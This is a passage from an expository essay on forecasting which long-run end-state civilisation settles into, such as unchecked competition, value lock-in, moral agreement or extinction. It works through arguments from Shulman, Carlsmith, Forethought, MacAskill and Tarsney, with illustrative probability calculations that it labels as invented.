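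Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, argued in 2012 that the disadvantage of having good values when settling space might be little more than a tiny, one-time loss. He imagined two civilisations that start settling an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy people, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts by spreading at nearly full speed, then build the societies they want once they have reached the last accessible galaxies.

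Until then, the Eudaimonians need to carry only an instruction about what to do later. A probe would already have to carry an AI, star maps and a vast technical library, so Shulman guessed that the instruction might increase the stored data by one part in a billion. Storage would be a small part of the probe's mass, so its speed might fall by only one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light year behind. Differences in the distances between stars would affect their relative progress far more.

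If space were infinite, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take almost everything beyond them. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, which limits the race. Shulman adds that error-correcting codes can prevent most of the copying mistakes that let biological evolution work, so the probes need not gradually turn into Locusts.

Hanson accepted that patient colonists could end up with a large share if they first competed as hard as everyone else. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience. Other readers asked whether a settled star system could be defended. If its owners have to keep up an arms race, the sacrifice their values require recurs every year, as in the top row of the table,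 and may be far larger than Shulman's calculation suggests.

Shulman's argument is strongest for people who want resources now so they can use them in the distant future. It is much weaker if they also value living well in the meantime, because a society that takes weekends off loses working time every week.

### Whether goodness can compete

In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith similarly distinguished between competing as a worker and competing with particular values. He thinks human workers won't be able to compete with AI in the long run. Human values might still compete if the AI systems that earn money and fight wars do so on behalf of people who then decide how to use the proceeds.

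Getting AI to serve those values could be expensive. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, notes that Carlsmith separates the cost of developing and using aligned AI from a disadvantage that the values themselves impose. For example, a rule against lying could put an AI at a disadvantage even if engineers could install the rule perfectly and at no cost.

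Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways competition can go wrong, which need different solutions. In an arms race, both sides may build weapons that neither wants, even though both would prefer an enforceable agreement to stop. Better technology for making commitments could help, because both sides gain from the deal. But no such deal is available with Locusts, who want to expand and consume as fast as possible, because a slower race would give them less of what they value.

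Shulman's colonists rely on what the researcher Paul Christiano calls strategy-stealing. People with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources, and so keep their share. Carlsmith lists several reasons why this may fail:

- Locusts could burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, while anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would hesitate.
- The most effective strategy might involve suffering or tyranny that people with good values would refuse to cause.
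- People who want to protect fragile human bodies have something that an enemy can threaten.
- Groups that don't care whether their values change can save the cost of protecting them.
- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion, whatever their merits.
- A group that acts without stopping to reflect may win by moving first, even if it would later regret its choice.

How much these matter depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as whether defence is easier than attack in space. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence is easier at about 80 per cent, and estimated that letting Locusts compete freely would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith was surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. He thinks the best futures would probably need considerable control over competition, at least to stop Locust-like groups from growing, but he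 fears this control could become tyrannical or end learning.

He is less sure that a world of Locusts would be worthless. They would need intelligence and a model of themselves to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and perhaps any such mind is conscious. They might also find cooperation useful. A forecaster can leave open how good such a world would be, but should not treat every sign of cooperation or intelligence as evidence that competition has weakened.

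*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how competition could weaken people's influence much sooner, without any sudden takeover by AI. Governments and companies serve human interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, buy things, fight and vote. If AI does most of this more cheaply, organisations that keep relying on people fall behind those that don't. People then have less power to object when states, markets or culture stop serving them, and decline in one of these areas makes decline in the others harder to correct.

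The argument does not require misaligned AI in the usual sense. Each system might faithfully serve its owner while competition among owners leaves most people with little influence, so an evolutionary future could follow even if engineers solve alignment. The argument is weaker evidence about the world a million years from now, because people might notice their loss of influence and stop it, or a small group of owners might win and lock in their own values.

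### What the post-AGI workshops found

Kulveit, Douglas, Nora Ammann and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, organised the workshop where Carlsmith spoke. Its topic was which stable arrangements a civilisation with AGI might settle into. Morgan MacInnes presented work with Dafoe arguing that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied with a model in which two competing states can reach a stable situation that preserves their citizens' welfare. If Patell is right, the pull of competition may depend on the number of rivals as well as how fierce they are.

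In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path to a world that respects human interests after AGI. He also complained that experts speculate too little, perhaps because speculation looks amateurish.

The organisers held a second workshop in San Diego in December 2025. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* announced a talk by Beren Millidge on when competition leads to values that we would recognise. One takeaway was that animals share many human values, which suggests that competition may preserve some of them. An organiser reported that there were still no good answers to how the world could be good for humans after AGI, although people had begun to agree on useful ways to approach the problem. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*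 still listed the question of which good stable states we might hope to reach for the third workshop, planned for Berkeley in May 2026.

The lack of a plan is a reason not to be confident that a good arrangement will arise by default, but it does not justify assigning a high probability to a bad outcome. A small, self-selected group cannot show in a few days of discussion that no good arrangement exists, and most people who lived through past changes could not have described the institutions that followed.

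### What would change the estimate for competition

The most useful evidence would show whether people's values put them at a disadvantage repeatedly or only once. If companies that spent heavily on staff welfare or AI safety kept losing market share to those that did not, a forecaster should expect a stronger pull from competition. If the companies that spent heavily kept their share for decades in fiercely competitive markets with little regulation, the pull is probably weaker. Their survival in a protected market would be much weaker evidence.

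A treaty that rivals could verify without trusting one another would lower the estimate of competition's pull, especially if it survived a serious attempt to cheat. Better evidence that defence has a lasting advantage would also lower it. Weapons that let a small lead decide a war would strengthen competition at first, but they might also let one power conquer the rest and end the competition. In that case, some of the probability should move to fixed values.

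### Whether reflection leads to agreement

Moral agreement could also pull a civilisation towards one end-state, if people who thought for long enough tended to reach the same conclusions. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. They call this WAM-convergence, for "widespread, accurate and motivational", and think it unlikely even under reasonably good conditions.

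The "moral agreement" row in the list of end-states is slightly easier to satisfy because it does not require people to be right. But they would have to act on the beliefs they share.

One argument for expecting agreement is that people already agree on a lot. Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes come from disagreements about facts. Two people who argue about legalising euthanasia, for instance, may disagree only about its consequences. Better evidence could settle such disputes, and AI could help people find it and correct mistakes in their reasoning.

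But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without sharing any deeper goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want would both cure diseases today. With much more power, the first might create minds in constant bliss and the second minds with complex ambitions, and each might see little value in what the other had made. Forethought compares them to people who set off from the same spot, who are bound to be close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

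People also have practical reasons to conform. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which had been a defining feature of the Church. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Such pressure can change sincere beliefs over time, so present agreement may partly reflect who has power.

Another argument relies on moral progress. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and the position of women have changed in a similar direction in many countries over the past few centuries. If reflection and education caused the change, it might continue. But Forethought suggests that liberal values might instead have spread because of which countries industrialised first and won the major wars, because they suit economies that depend on educated workers, or because countries gain trade by fitting in. Any of these causes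 might stop working after AGI. Past progress also often depended on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves, which farm animals cannot do and digital minds might be designed not to do.

Greater wealth could make people more altruistic, since a person who has everything they want for themselves may give the rest away. So far the evidence for this is weak. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, only 6 per cent of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion in wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit, such as wanting to own as many galaxies as possible or more monuments than a rival.

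Patient people may also come to control more wealth, because they save and invest while others spend. Altruists who care about the distant future would benefit from this, but so would patient egoists and fanatics. If patient values became dominant this way, the cause would be selection rather than reflection, so the result would not count as moral agreement.

### What realism and subjectivism predict

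The chance of agreement depends partly on whether there are moral facts that everyone could discover. Moral realists say such facts exist and don't depend on what anyone thinks. Subjectivists say morality depends on people's own preferences, or on the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. MacAskill suggests that people who reject realism can replace the "correct" moral view with the preferences they would have after such reflection.

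If moral realism is true, careful thinkers might come to agree about ethics as they do about physics. But Forethought argues that the correct view could seem strange or even alien, so people might not want to follow it. Some philosophers think that sincerely believing something is wrong always gives a person at least some motivation to avoid it. If so, people could avoid being motivated this way by refusing to learn the truth. Other philosophers think a person can believe something is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it, in which case everyone might know the truth and ignore it.

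If subjectivism is true, people would be more willing to act on their conclusions, because the conclusions would come from what they already want. But different people want different things. They may also disagree about how to reflect, for example about how much weight to give simple principles over strong intuitions. Even two people who wanted to create as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experiences count as happiness and which kinds of mind produce it best.

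Assadi is somewhat more open to the possibility of moral agreement under subjectivism, because suitably idealised preferences might be nearly universal. But he too thinks it is less likely than under realism, since there may be no single right way to idealise them.

A forecaster who is unsure which theory is true can combine the estimates. Suppose realism has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If it is, there is an 80 per cent chance that people come to share the same moral beliefs, and then a 30 per cent chance that they act on them. If realism is false, there is a 5 per cent chance that people come to share the same goals. There is also a 50 per cent chance that civilisation gets a fair opportunity to reflect at all:

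0.5 × [(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.05)] ≈ 0.07

With these invented figures, the chance of moral agreement is about 7 per cent. If the chance that people act on shared beliefs rose from 30 to 80 per cent, the chance of agreement would rise to about 17 per cent. A convincing proof of realism would raise it only to 12 per cent, because people could still ignore the moral facts they discovered.

The opportunity to reflect is a separate factor because several things could remove it. Humanity might die out, early decisions might close off the alternatives, or competition might decide the outcome even if nearly everyone shares the same moral view. Ideas that spread easily could also become common and discourage people from questioning them.

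### Trade in place of agreement

People with different values can still cooperate if they want different things. Forethought imagines a majority with ordinary moral views and a minority who want as much happiness as possible in the universe. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a society they like, while the minority took all the other galaxies. Both groups might think the result was close to the best possible.

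Groups could also trade because they care about different places or times, or because some are more willing to take risks. In other cases, one use of resources could satisfy both groups. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they might create people who are blissful and wise. Advanced AI could help by finding deals that nobody had noticed and enforcing them.

Trade works much less well when groups want as much as possible of the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two people who care above all about worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. Great wealth could make such conflicts more common, since people who have satisfied their modest wishes may turn to unlimited ones.

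Threats are another obstacle. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless a person who does care hands over resources. Even if the victim complies, they may end up worse off than if the two had never met. Forethought thinks that carrying out even a small share of such threats could destroy much of the future's value on many moral views.

Trade would also achieve less if a few people held most of the power, because the bargaining would represent fewer values. A dictator has no need to trade with people who control nothing. Majority rule can cause a similar problem if most people ban something that matters a lot to a minority and very little to themselves.

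MacAskill's changing estimates give some idea of how much these arguments matter. He once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average have less than 1 per cent of the value it could have. The arguments about agreement and trade persuaded him to raise this to nearly 10 per cent, and after further analysis he lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent.

A lasting bargain belongs under fixed values in the list of end-states, because it keeps each side's goals steady while they continue to disagree. Evidence that trade works should therefore move probability from unchecked competition to fixed values. The same evidence raises the probability of strong multilateral coordination, which is one of Assadi's three conditions, so a forecaster should not count successful trade as a further condition in the lower bound.

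If people and AI systems started with very different values, reflected for a long time without influencing one another, and kept reaching the same detailed moral conclusions, the estimate for moral agreement should rise. Agreement among AI systems that had learned from the same texts would be much weaker evidence. Forethought doubts the common view that humans would agree with one another but not with AI or aliens, because shared human preferences seem too vague to settle the details. Agreement among humans alone would be unexpected if that argument is right, so it would also be a reason to raise the estimate.

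It would also help to observe what people do when they reflect and reach a conclusion they dislike. Moral agreement would look more likely if they regularly changed how they used their money and power after accepting an argument they had hoped to reject, and less likely if they mostly chose advisers who already shared their views, however good the advice became.

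## Combining rates of entry with persistence

A forecast needs both the rate of entry into an end-state and its persistence. The entry rate is the chance per year that civilisation moves from its present open condition into that end-state. Persistence depends on the yearly chance of leaving it. A strong pull towards competition makes civilisation more likely to enter a competitive end-state, but does not show how long it will stay there.

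Tomasik compares a stable goal to a hole on a golf course. A ball rolling at random may eventually drop into the hole and stay there. But it may never reach the hole, or something may knock it out again. If there are several holes, the one that balls fall into most often may not be the one they stay in longest.

### End-states that nobody can leave

An absorbing state is one that civilisation never leaves once it has entered. Suppose every end-state is absorbing, and each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance of entering unchecked competition, a 0.05 per cent chance of a lock-in of someone's values and a 0.02 per cent chance of extinction. These rates are invented, as are all the others below that have no named source. The chance that civilisation ends up in a particular state is then:

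P(end-state) = its entry rate / sum of all the entry rates

The annual rates add up to 0.17 per cent, so the probability that civilisation enters competition first is 0.1 / 0.17, or 59 per cent. The probability is 29 per cent for lock-in and 12 per cent for extinction. The average wait before civilisation enters any of the three is 1 / 0.0017, or about 590 years.

Civilisation can therefore tend strongly towards one end-state even if another would be perfectly stable. In this example, lock-in would last for ever if anyone achieved it, but competition is twice as likely because civilisation usually reaches it first. If the rate of entry into competition were ten times as high, at 1 per cent a year, the probability of lock-in would fall to about 5 per cent. Better evidence that AI can preserve values would not raise that figure unless it also made someone more likely to try.

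Dividing all three rates by ten leaves the final shares unchanged, but the average wait grows to about 5,900 years. The chance that civilisation is still open after 1,000 years rises from 18 to 84 per cent. At these lower rates, a forecaster who gives only the final shares omits the most likely situation in the year 3000, which is that civilisation is still open.

The rates may also change over time, in which case the order in which things become possible matters a great deal. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill expects AGI to bring many of the technologies relevant to lock-in within years or decades. He thinks the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

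Suppose the yearly chances are 1 per cent for lock-in, 0.2 per cent for competition and 0.1 per cent for extinction during the first century after AGI, then return to the figures above. Civilisation would have a 73 per cent chance of entering an end-state during that century, so that century would affect the outcome more than all later ones combined. Lock-in's final share would rise from 29 to 64 per cent.

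### End-states that end

We now set extinction aside and assume that civilisation can escape from both competition and lock-in. Competition has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each year, so it lasts 10,000 years on average. Lock-in has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of ending each year, so it lasts a million years on average. When either ends, civilisation becomes open again and faces the same entry rates as before.

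In the long run, the share of time that civilisation spends in each state is proportional to the state's entry rate multiplied by its average duration:

- Competition: 0.001 × 10,000 = 10
- Lock-in: 0.0005 × 1,000,000 = 500

For every year in the open condition, civilisation therefore spends an average of 10 years in competition and 500 in lock-in. Of these 511 years, 98 per cent are in lock-in, 2 per cent in competition and 0.2 per cent in the open condition. Lock-in takes up most of the time because it lasts a hundred times as long as competition, even though civilisation is twice as likely to enter competition.

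It takes a long time to reach those shares. If civilisation starts in the open condition, the probabilities change as follows:

| Year | Competition | Lock-in | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 5% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 26% | 24% |
| 9,500 | 48% | 48% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 4% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Long run | 2% | 98% | 0.2% |

For the first few thousand years, competition is more likely than lock-in because its entry rate is higher. Then competition ends in more of the possible futures, and each time it does, there is another one-in-three chance that lock-in comes next. Lock-in rarely ends, so its probability keeps growing. A forecast of competition and a forecast of lock-in could therefore both be right about the same civilisation if the first is for the year 1,000 and the second is for the year 100,000.

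The path also depends on which state civilisation enters when another ends. Competition might end because one power defeats all the others and then locks in its own values. If it always ended that way, lock-in would become more likely than competition after about 3,500 years instead of 9,500.

The 98 per cent is the chance that some set of values is locked in, not the chance that a particular constitution or religion survives. If a hundred sets of values were equally likely to be the ones locked in, each would have about a 1 per cent chance of being in force on a given date in the distant future.

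### Whether a fixed yearly chance makes entry certain

Forethought argues that if there is a fixed probability of entering a stable state every year, we should expect societies to end up in one eventually. With a yearly chance *p*, the probability of not having entered one after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. At 0.05 per cent a year, civilisation has a 39 per cent chance of entering one within 1,000 years and 99 per cent within 10,000.

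The argument depends on the word "fixed". Suppose the chance in year *n* is 1 per cent divided by *n*², so that it is 1 per cent in the first year, 0.25 per cent in the second and 0.01 per cent in the tenth. The chance of never entering is then:

(1 − 0.01/1²) × (1 − 0.01/2²) × (1 − 0.01/3²) × … ≈ 0.98

Civilisation has some chance of entering the state in every future year, but it will probably never do so, because the yearly chances add up to about 1.6 per cent. In general, if the chance is below 100 per cent each year, entry is certain only when the yearly chances add up to infinity.

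A slower decline leads to an intermediate case. If the chance of entry in year *n* is 1 per cent divided by *n*, the sum of the chances is infinite and entry is certain in the end. But there is still an 87 per cent chance that it has not happened after a million years, so the eventual certainty is of little use in a forecast with a million-year horizon.

The yearly chance of entry might fall because people get better at preventing lock-in, or because they spread through space until no one can control them all. The chance a forecaster should assign can also fall because the true rate is unknown. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney notes that when an event has a constant but unknown rate, every year without it is evidence that the rate is low. Suppose the entry rate is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent a year or zero. At first, the forecaster should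 expect 0.05 per cent a year. After 1,000 years without entry, the probability that the rate is 0.1 per cent has dropped to 27 per cent, and the expected rate to 0.027 per cent. The initial probability that entry ever happens is only 50 per cent, because it never happens if the rate is zero.

A process that changes for a long time need not settle down. Life, for example, has evolved for billions of years without reaching a fixed set of species. However, no species has ever understood evolution well enough to try to stop it, and people with AGI might understand social change well enough to try to stop that.

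Forethought has a good reply to the idea that the chance of entering a stable state could fall towards zero. Many stable states do not seem too unlikely today. If all of them became permanently very unlikely, something must have changed for good, so society would already be stable in at least one respect. For example, it might have made dictatorship impossible for ever.

This reply is stronger against the idea that nothing will ever settle than against D, the view that people's choices will never become predictable even a thousand years ahead. For example, a constitution could protect free debate for a million years and still leave people's other choices as hard to predict as ever.

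Modest persistence would be enough to refute D. A lock-in with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each year has a 90 per cent chance of lasting for a millennium, so a well-informed observer could predict a great deal about that millennium. With a fixed entry rate, D could hold mainly if extinction came before lock-in. If lock-in and extinction were the only possibilities, with chances of 0.05 and 0.02 per cent a year respectively, there would be a 29 per cent chance of extinction coming first. D therefore looks unlikely if the chance of entry stays roughly constant for tens of thousands of years, but the fixed-chance argument gives no reason to think it will.

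### Lock-in escape velocity

The chance of leaving a lock-in can fall too, and a regime could work to reduce it. MacAskill calls the result "lock-in escape velocity". He imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. During that decade, they make it very likely that they will keep power for another 20 years, which they use to secure the next 40, and so on. They don't need a method for ruling for a million years, because they only have to secure each period before the previous one ends.

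Suppose the regime has a 5 per cent chance of failing at each stage. Twenty stages of 10, 20, 40 years and so on would take about ten million years, and the chance of surviving them all is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

In its first decade, this regime has a yearly risk of about 0.5 per cent. If the risk stayed at that level, the regime would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting even 1,000 years. Its chance is much higher because each stage is twice as long as the one before but carries no more total risk.

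With a constant 5 per cent chance of failure per stage, the regime will still fall eventually. To become permanent, it would also have to make each stage safer than the last. If the chance of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves at each stage, the chances add up to 20 per cent, and the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for good. Most of the risk falls in the first three stages, which take 70 years.

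MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity, because AGI could arrive within decades. The founders of the United States, for example, wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than 200 years. If the country develops superintelligence first and builds AI-run institutions on those values, the founders might turn out to have influenced the very distant future.

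Many regimes have also failed early. As Forethought points out, Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. The American constitution is a striking example partly because it survived, and anyone estimating the chance of failure would also have to count the constitutions that failed. Past regimes are an imperfect guide to ones run by AI, but AGI would not help a regime that collapsed before AGI was developed.

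The stages may not be independent either. A regime could have a flaw, such as a mistake in how it trained its AI, that will eventually bring it down however well it prepares for everything else. If the chance of such a flaw is 30 per cent, the 81 per cent falls to 57 per cent.

Control can expand in scope as well as duration. MacAskill suggests that a group might first secure its own position and only later fix particular laws, or that the whole world might agree on a few minimal moral rules that gradually lead to stricter ones. Forethought adds that values may not become locked in at any sharp point. A forecaster therefore has to decide when a lock-in counts as having begun, and use that starting point for both the entry rate and the persistence. If a regime begins its first secure decade in 0.14 per cent of years, and 36 per cent of those regimes go on to last ten million years, the entry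 rate for a lasting lock-in is about 0.05 per cent a year. Combining the 0.14 per cent figure with the persistence of only the regimes that lasted would overstate that rate almost threefold.

### How many mistakes it takes to leave

Economists have studied which of several stable arrangements will prevail when people occasionally make mistakes. The best-known papers are *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993) by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) by Peyton Young. In both, people repeatedly choose between conventions and usually pick whichever works best given others' choices. They respond to the whole population's current choices in the first paper, and to a sample of recent choices in the second. A convention is stochastically stable if its long-run share of the time does not fall to zero as mistakes become vanishingly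 rare.

Suppose 12 countries choose each year between two technical standards, A and B. Choosing A earns a country 1 point for every country that uses A, and choosing B earns it 2 points for every country that uses B. Each country looks at last year's choices and picks the standard that would have given it more points. Countries therefore choose A if fewer than four used B last year, and B if more than four did. If exactly four did, the two standards score equally and the group could move to either one.

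Once all 12 countries use A, they will keep using it unless at least four of them choose B by mistake in the same year. Once they all use B, it takes at least eight simultaneous mistakes to leave. If each country has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake in any year, and ties at exactly four go each way half the time, the average waits are roughly:

| Starting point | Mistakes needed | 1% chance of a mistake | 0.1% chance of a mistake |
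|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses A | 4 | 400,000 years | 4 billion years |
| Everyone uses B | 8 | 40 trillion years | Far longer |

B is therefore the stochastically stable convention. With a 1 per cent chance of mistakes, the group spends about 100 million times as long using B as using A.

A group that starts with A can still keep it for a very long time. If mistakes have a 0.1 per cent chance, B's long-run share is even closer to 100 per cent, but the group has only about a 0.02 per cent chance of leaving A within a million years. Making mistakes rarer raises B's long-run share but also lengthens the wait for the group to switch. A forecaster with a million-year horizon would therefore learn more from the group's starting convention than from knowing which convention is stochastically stable.

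The model also suggests that differences in persistence might come from the number of safeguards. An institution that falls only if eight safeguards fail at once will last far longer than one that falls when four do. But, as with stored copies of a mind, this holds only if the failures are independent. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing every safeguard at once would cut the average time before leaving B from 40 trillion years to about a million years.

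A convention doesn't have to be good to prevail. Kandori, Mailath and Rob found that when one convention is safer for people who are unsure what others will do, and another would leave everyone better off, the safer one can win in the long run. People could be stuck for a very long time with a convention they would all prefer to replace.

### The rate of extinction

We have better evidence about natural extinction than about the other ways the open period might end, because humanity has already survived natural hazards for a long time. In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 87,000 chance of killing everyone each year, the chance of surviving that long would have been:

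(1 − 1/87,000)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" uses the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years to put an upper limit on the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes. If that probability were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving so long would be less than one in a million. On this evidence, the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The longer history of the genus *Homo* suggests a rate below 1 in 870,000.

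If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to collect the evidence, so survival could seem more likely than it was. The researchers thought this bias was unlikely to change their limits much. Their figures are also consistent with how long other mammal species tend to last.

These are upper limits, so they cannot show that humanity would survive natural hazards for a million years. They also leave out human-made dangers, which are probably much greater now. The 0.02 per cent in the earlier example is 1 in 5,000, so most of it would have to come from war, engineered diseases, AI or other human causes.

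We have no long record of surviving those dangers. The most pessimistic academic estimate Tarsney knows of came from the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity an even chance of surviving the next century, which implies an annual risk of about 0.7 per cent. Most of the other estimates Tarsney cites imply at least 0.01 per cent a year.

Whether a rate like that could last for thousands of years depends on where the danger comes from. Thomas Sittler's *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018) contrasts two possibilities. If a few causes, such as wars and pandemics, account for most of the risk, then a civilisation that has survived for a thousand centuries has probably dealt with them, and its risk should be lower than ours. But if people keep inventing dangerous technologies without limit, each invention brings a new risk, however well they have learned to handle the old ones.

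At a constant 10 per cent risk per century, civilisation would last another 9 centuries on average. If the risk drops to 0.1 per cent after the first ten centuries, the average rises to about 350 centuries, even though the chance of surviving those ten is only 35 per cent. But even a risk of one in a million per century would make it almost impossible to survive for a billion years.

Sittler mentions two developments that could permanently lower the risk. Civilisation might run out of important technologies to invent, although it would have to survive inventing them first. If 500 of them each carried a 1 per cent risk, the chance of surviving them all would be about 0.7 per cent. People might also settle around many stars, so that a local disaster could no longer kill everyone. Tarsney doubts that distance would help much against engineered diseases or hostile AI, two of the risks that worry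 people most.

Putting extinction back into the example with competition and lock-in changes the result, because extinction is the only one of the three from which civilisation cannot recover. Suppose extinction can happen only in the open condition, at 0.02 per cent a year. After a million years, there is about a 53 per cent chance of lock-in, a 46 per cent chance of extinction and less than a 1 per cent chance of competition. Although extinction has the lowest entry rate of the three, its probability is by then almost as high as that of lock-in, and would eventually reach 100 per cent. The 98 per cent for lock-in applies only to futures in which civilisation survives.

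### What might follow extinction

Extinction is permanent for a species, but another civilisation could take its place. If humans disappeared and most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks another species would more likely than not develop technology and rebuild civilisation while the Earth remained habitable. Even if none did, he gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe.

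If both chances are 50 per cent and independent, there is a 75 per cent chance that someone replaces us. MacAskill suggests that preventing human extinction might then be worth, for example, 75 per cent less than people usually think, assuming the replacements would do as well as we would.

Replacement would probably be very slow. A 50 per cent chance over 500 million years, spread evenly, is about a 0.14 per cent chance in any one million years, so a forecaster with a million-year horizon can safely treat extinction as absorbing. With a horizon of several hundred million years, whether extinction can be treated this way depends on the question. A civilisation descended from raccoons would affect a forecast of whether the Earth had a civilisation, but not one of whether humans or their machines survived. The new civilisation would also start in an open condition, with its own chances of competition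 and lock-in.

### Events that cancel long-run effects

The same mathematics can show how long the effects of a decision will last. Tarsney considers an action that makes some lasting condition, such as the existence of a civilisation, slightly more likely to hold in a thousand years, and asks what could later cancel that difference.

There are two possibilities. A disaster could end the condition after the action had brought it about. Or the condition could come about anyway in the world where nobody had acted, for example because another species built a civilisation after we died out. Tarsney calls both "exogenous nullifying events". If they happen at a combined rate of *r* per year, the chance that the original action still makes a difference after *t* years is:

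e⁻ʳᵗ

A condition with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 0.005 per cent chance of lasting 100,000. Forecasters can easily overlook other events that would bring about the same condition. For example, stopping a dictator from locking in his values will make little difference to whether the distant future is locked in if someone else would do the same a few centuries later.

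The earlier example with competition and lock-in shows this fading. If one civilisation starts in lock-in and an otherwise identical one starts in competition, their probabilities of being in lock-in differ by 100 percentage points at first. The gap halves about every 21,000 years and is 4 points after 100,000 years. Frequent changes between end-states therefore make the long-run shares depend less on early events, which weakens the contingency in E, though whose values are locked in could still depend on how things started.

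Tarsney uses his model to compare spending $1 million on health programmes in poor countries, which could provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk of extinction. He assumes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. The money would pay for about two trillionths of that work, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

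If humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life every year, that tiny increase is worth 0.00012 healthy years for each year that the effect lasts. To beat the health programmes, the effect would have to last about 83 million years on average:

10,000 / 0.00012 ≈ 83 million

So *r* would have to be below about 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney thinks this limit is extremely demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves could exceed it on its own.

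The result changes if people eventually settle other stars. Tarsney assumes that they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and that each star supports 300 million people. The number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Reducing extinction risk is then the better choice if *r* is below about 0.000135, or 1 in 7,400 a year. Because a longer-lasting effect also reaches a larger population, cutting *r* by a factor of ten can make the action 10,000 times as valuable.

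He chose cautious figures for most of the other quantities, so these limits may be too strict. For example, if the money reduced the risk by one in ten billion and the solar system supported 100 times as much value as today, the action would be worthwhile at any *r* below about 0.6 per cent a year, even without settling other stars. He is fairly confident that *r* is below 1 per cent, but he can't rule out a value so low that nothing would cancel the effect for trillions of years.

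Small chances of a very low *r* therefore greatly affect the comparison. Tarsney shows that if we give a 1 in 1,000 chance to settling other stars and, if that happens, a 1 in 1,000 chance to *r* being one in a million or less, reducing extinction risk is at least 47 times as valuable as the health programmes. He admits some unease about letting such unlikely possibilities decide the matter. They might justify spending the money on reducing extinction risk, but they would barely change a forecast.

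## Deciding how far to trust the numbers

A forecaster who wants to replace invented entry rates with real ones can study how earlier long-range forecasts turned out, or ask experts. Neither helps much with a million-year horizon, but both give some idea of which numbers to trust more.

### The record of long-range forecasts

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead tend to be. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had to make such forecasts itself. His main finding was that the record of such forecasts is very hard to learn from.

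Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, someone predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't specify how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. A 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to score because it can be compared with the actual figure of about 370. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the researchers who looked for the true number found figures only for other years.

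Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were. Someone who is right half the time has done well if she claimed to be 50 per cent sure, but badly if she claimed 90. Without a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of past trends, nobody can tell a skilful forecast from an easy one. Many of the exercises Muehlhauser found had no firm plan to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

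*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) avoided several of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked how likely particular borders were to change. By 2022, the researchers could score all the answers.

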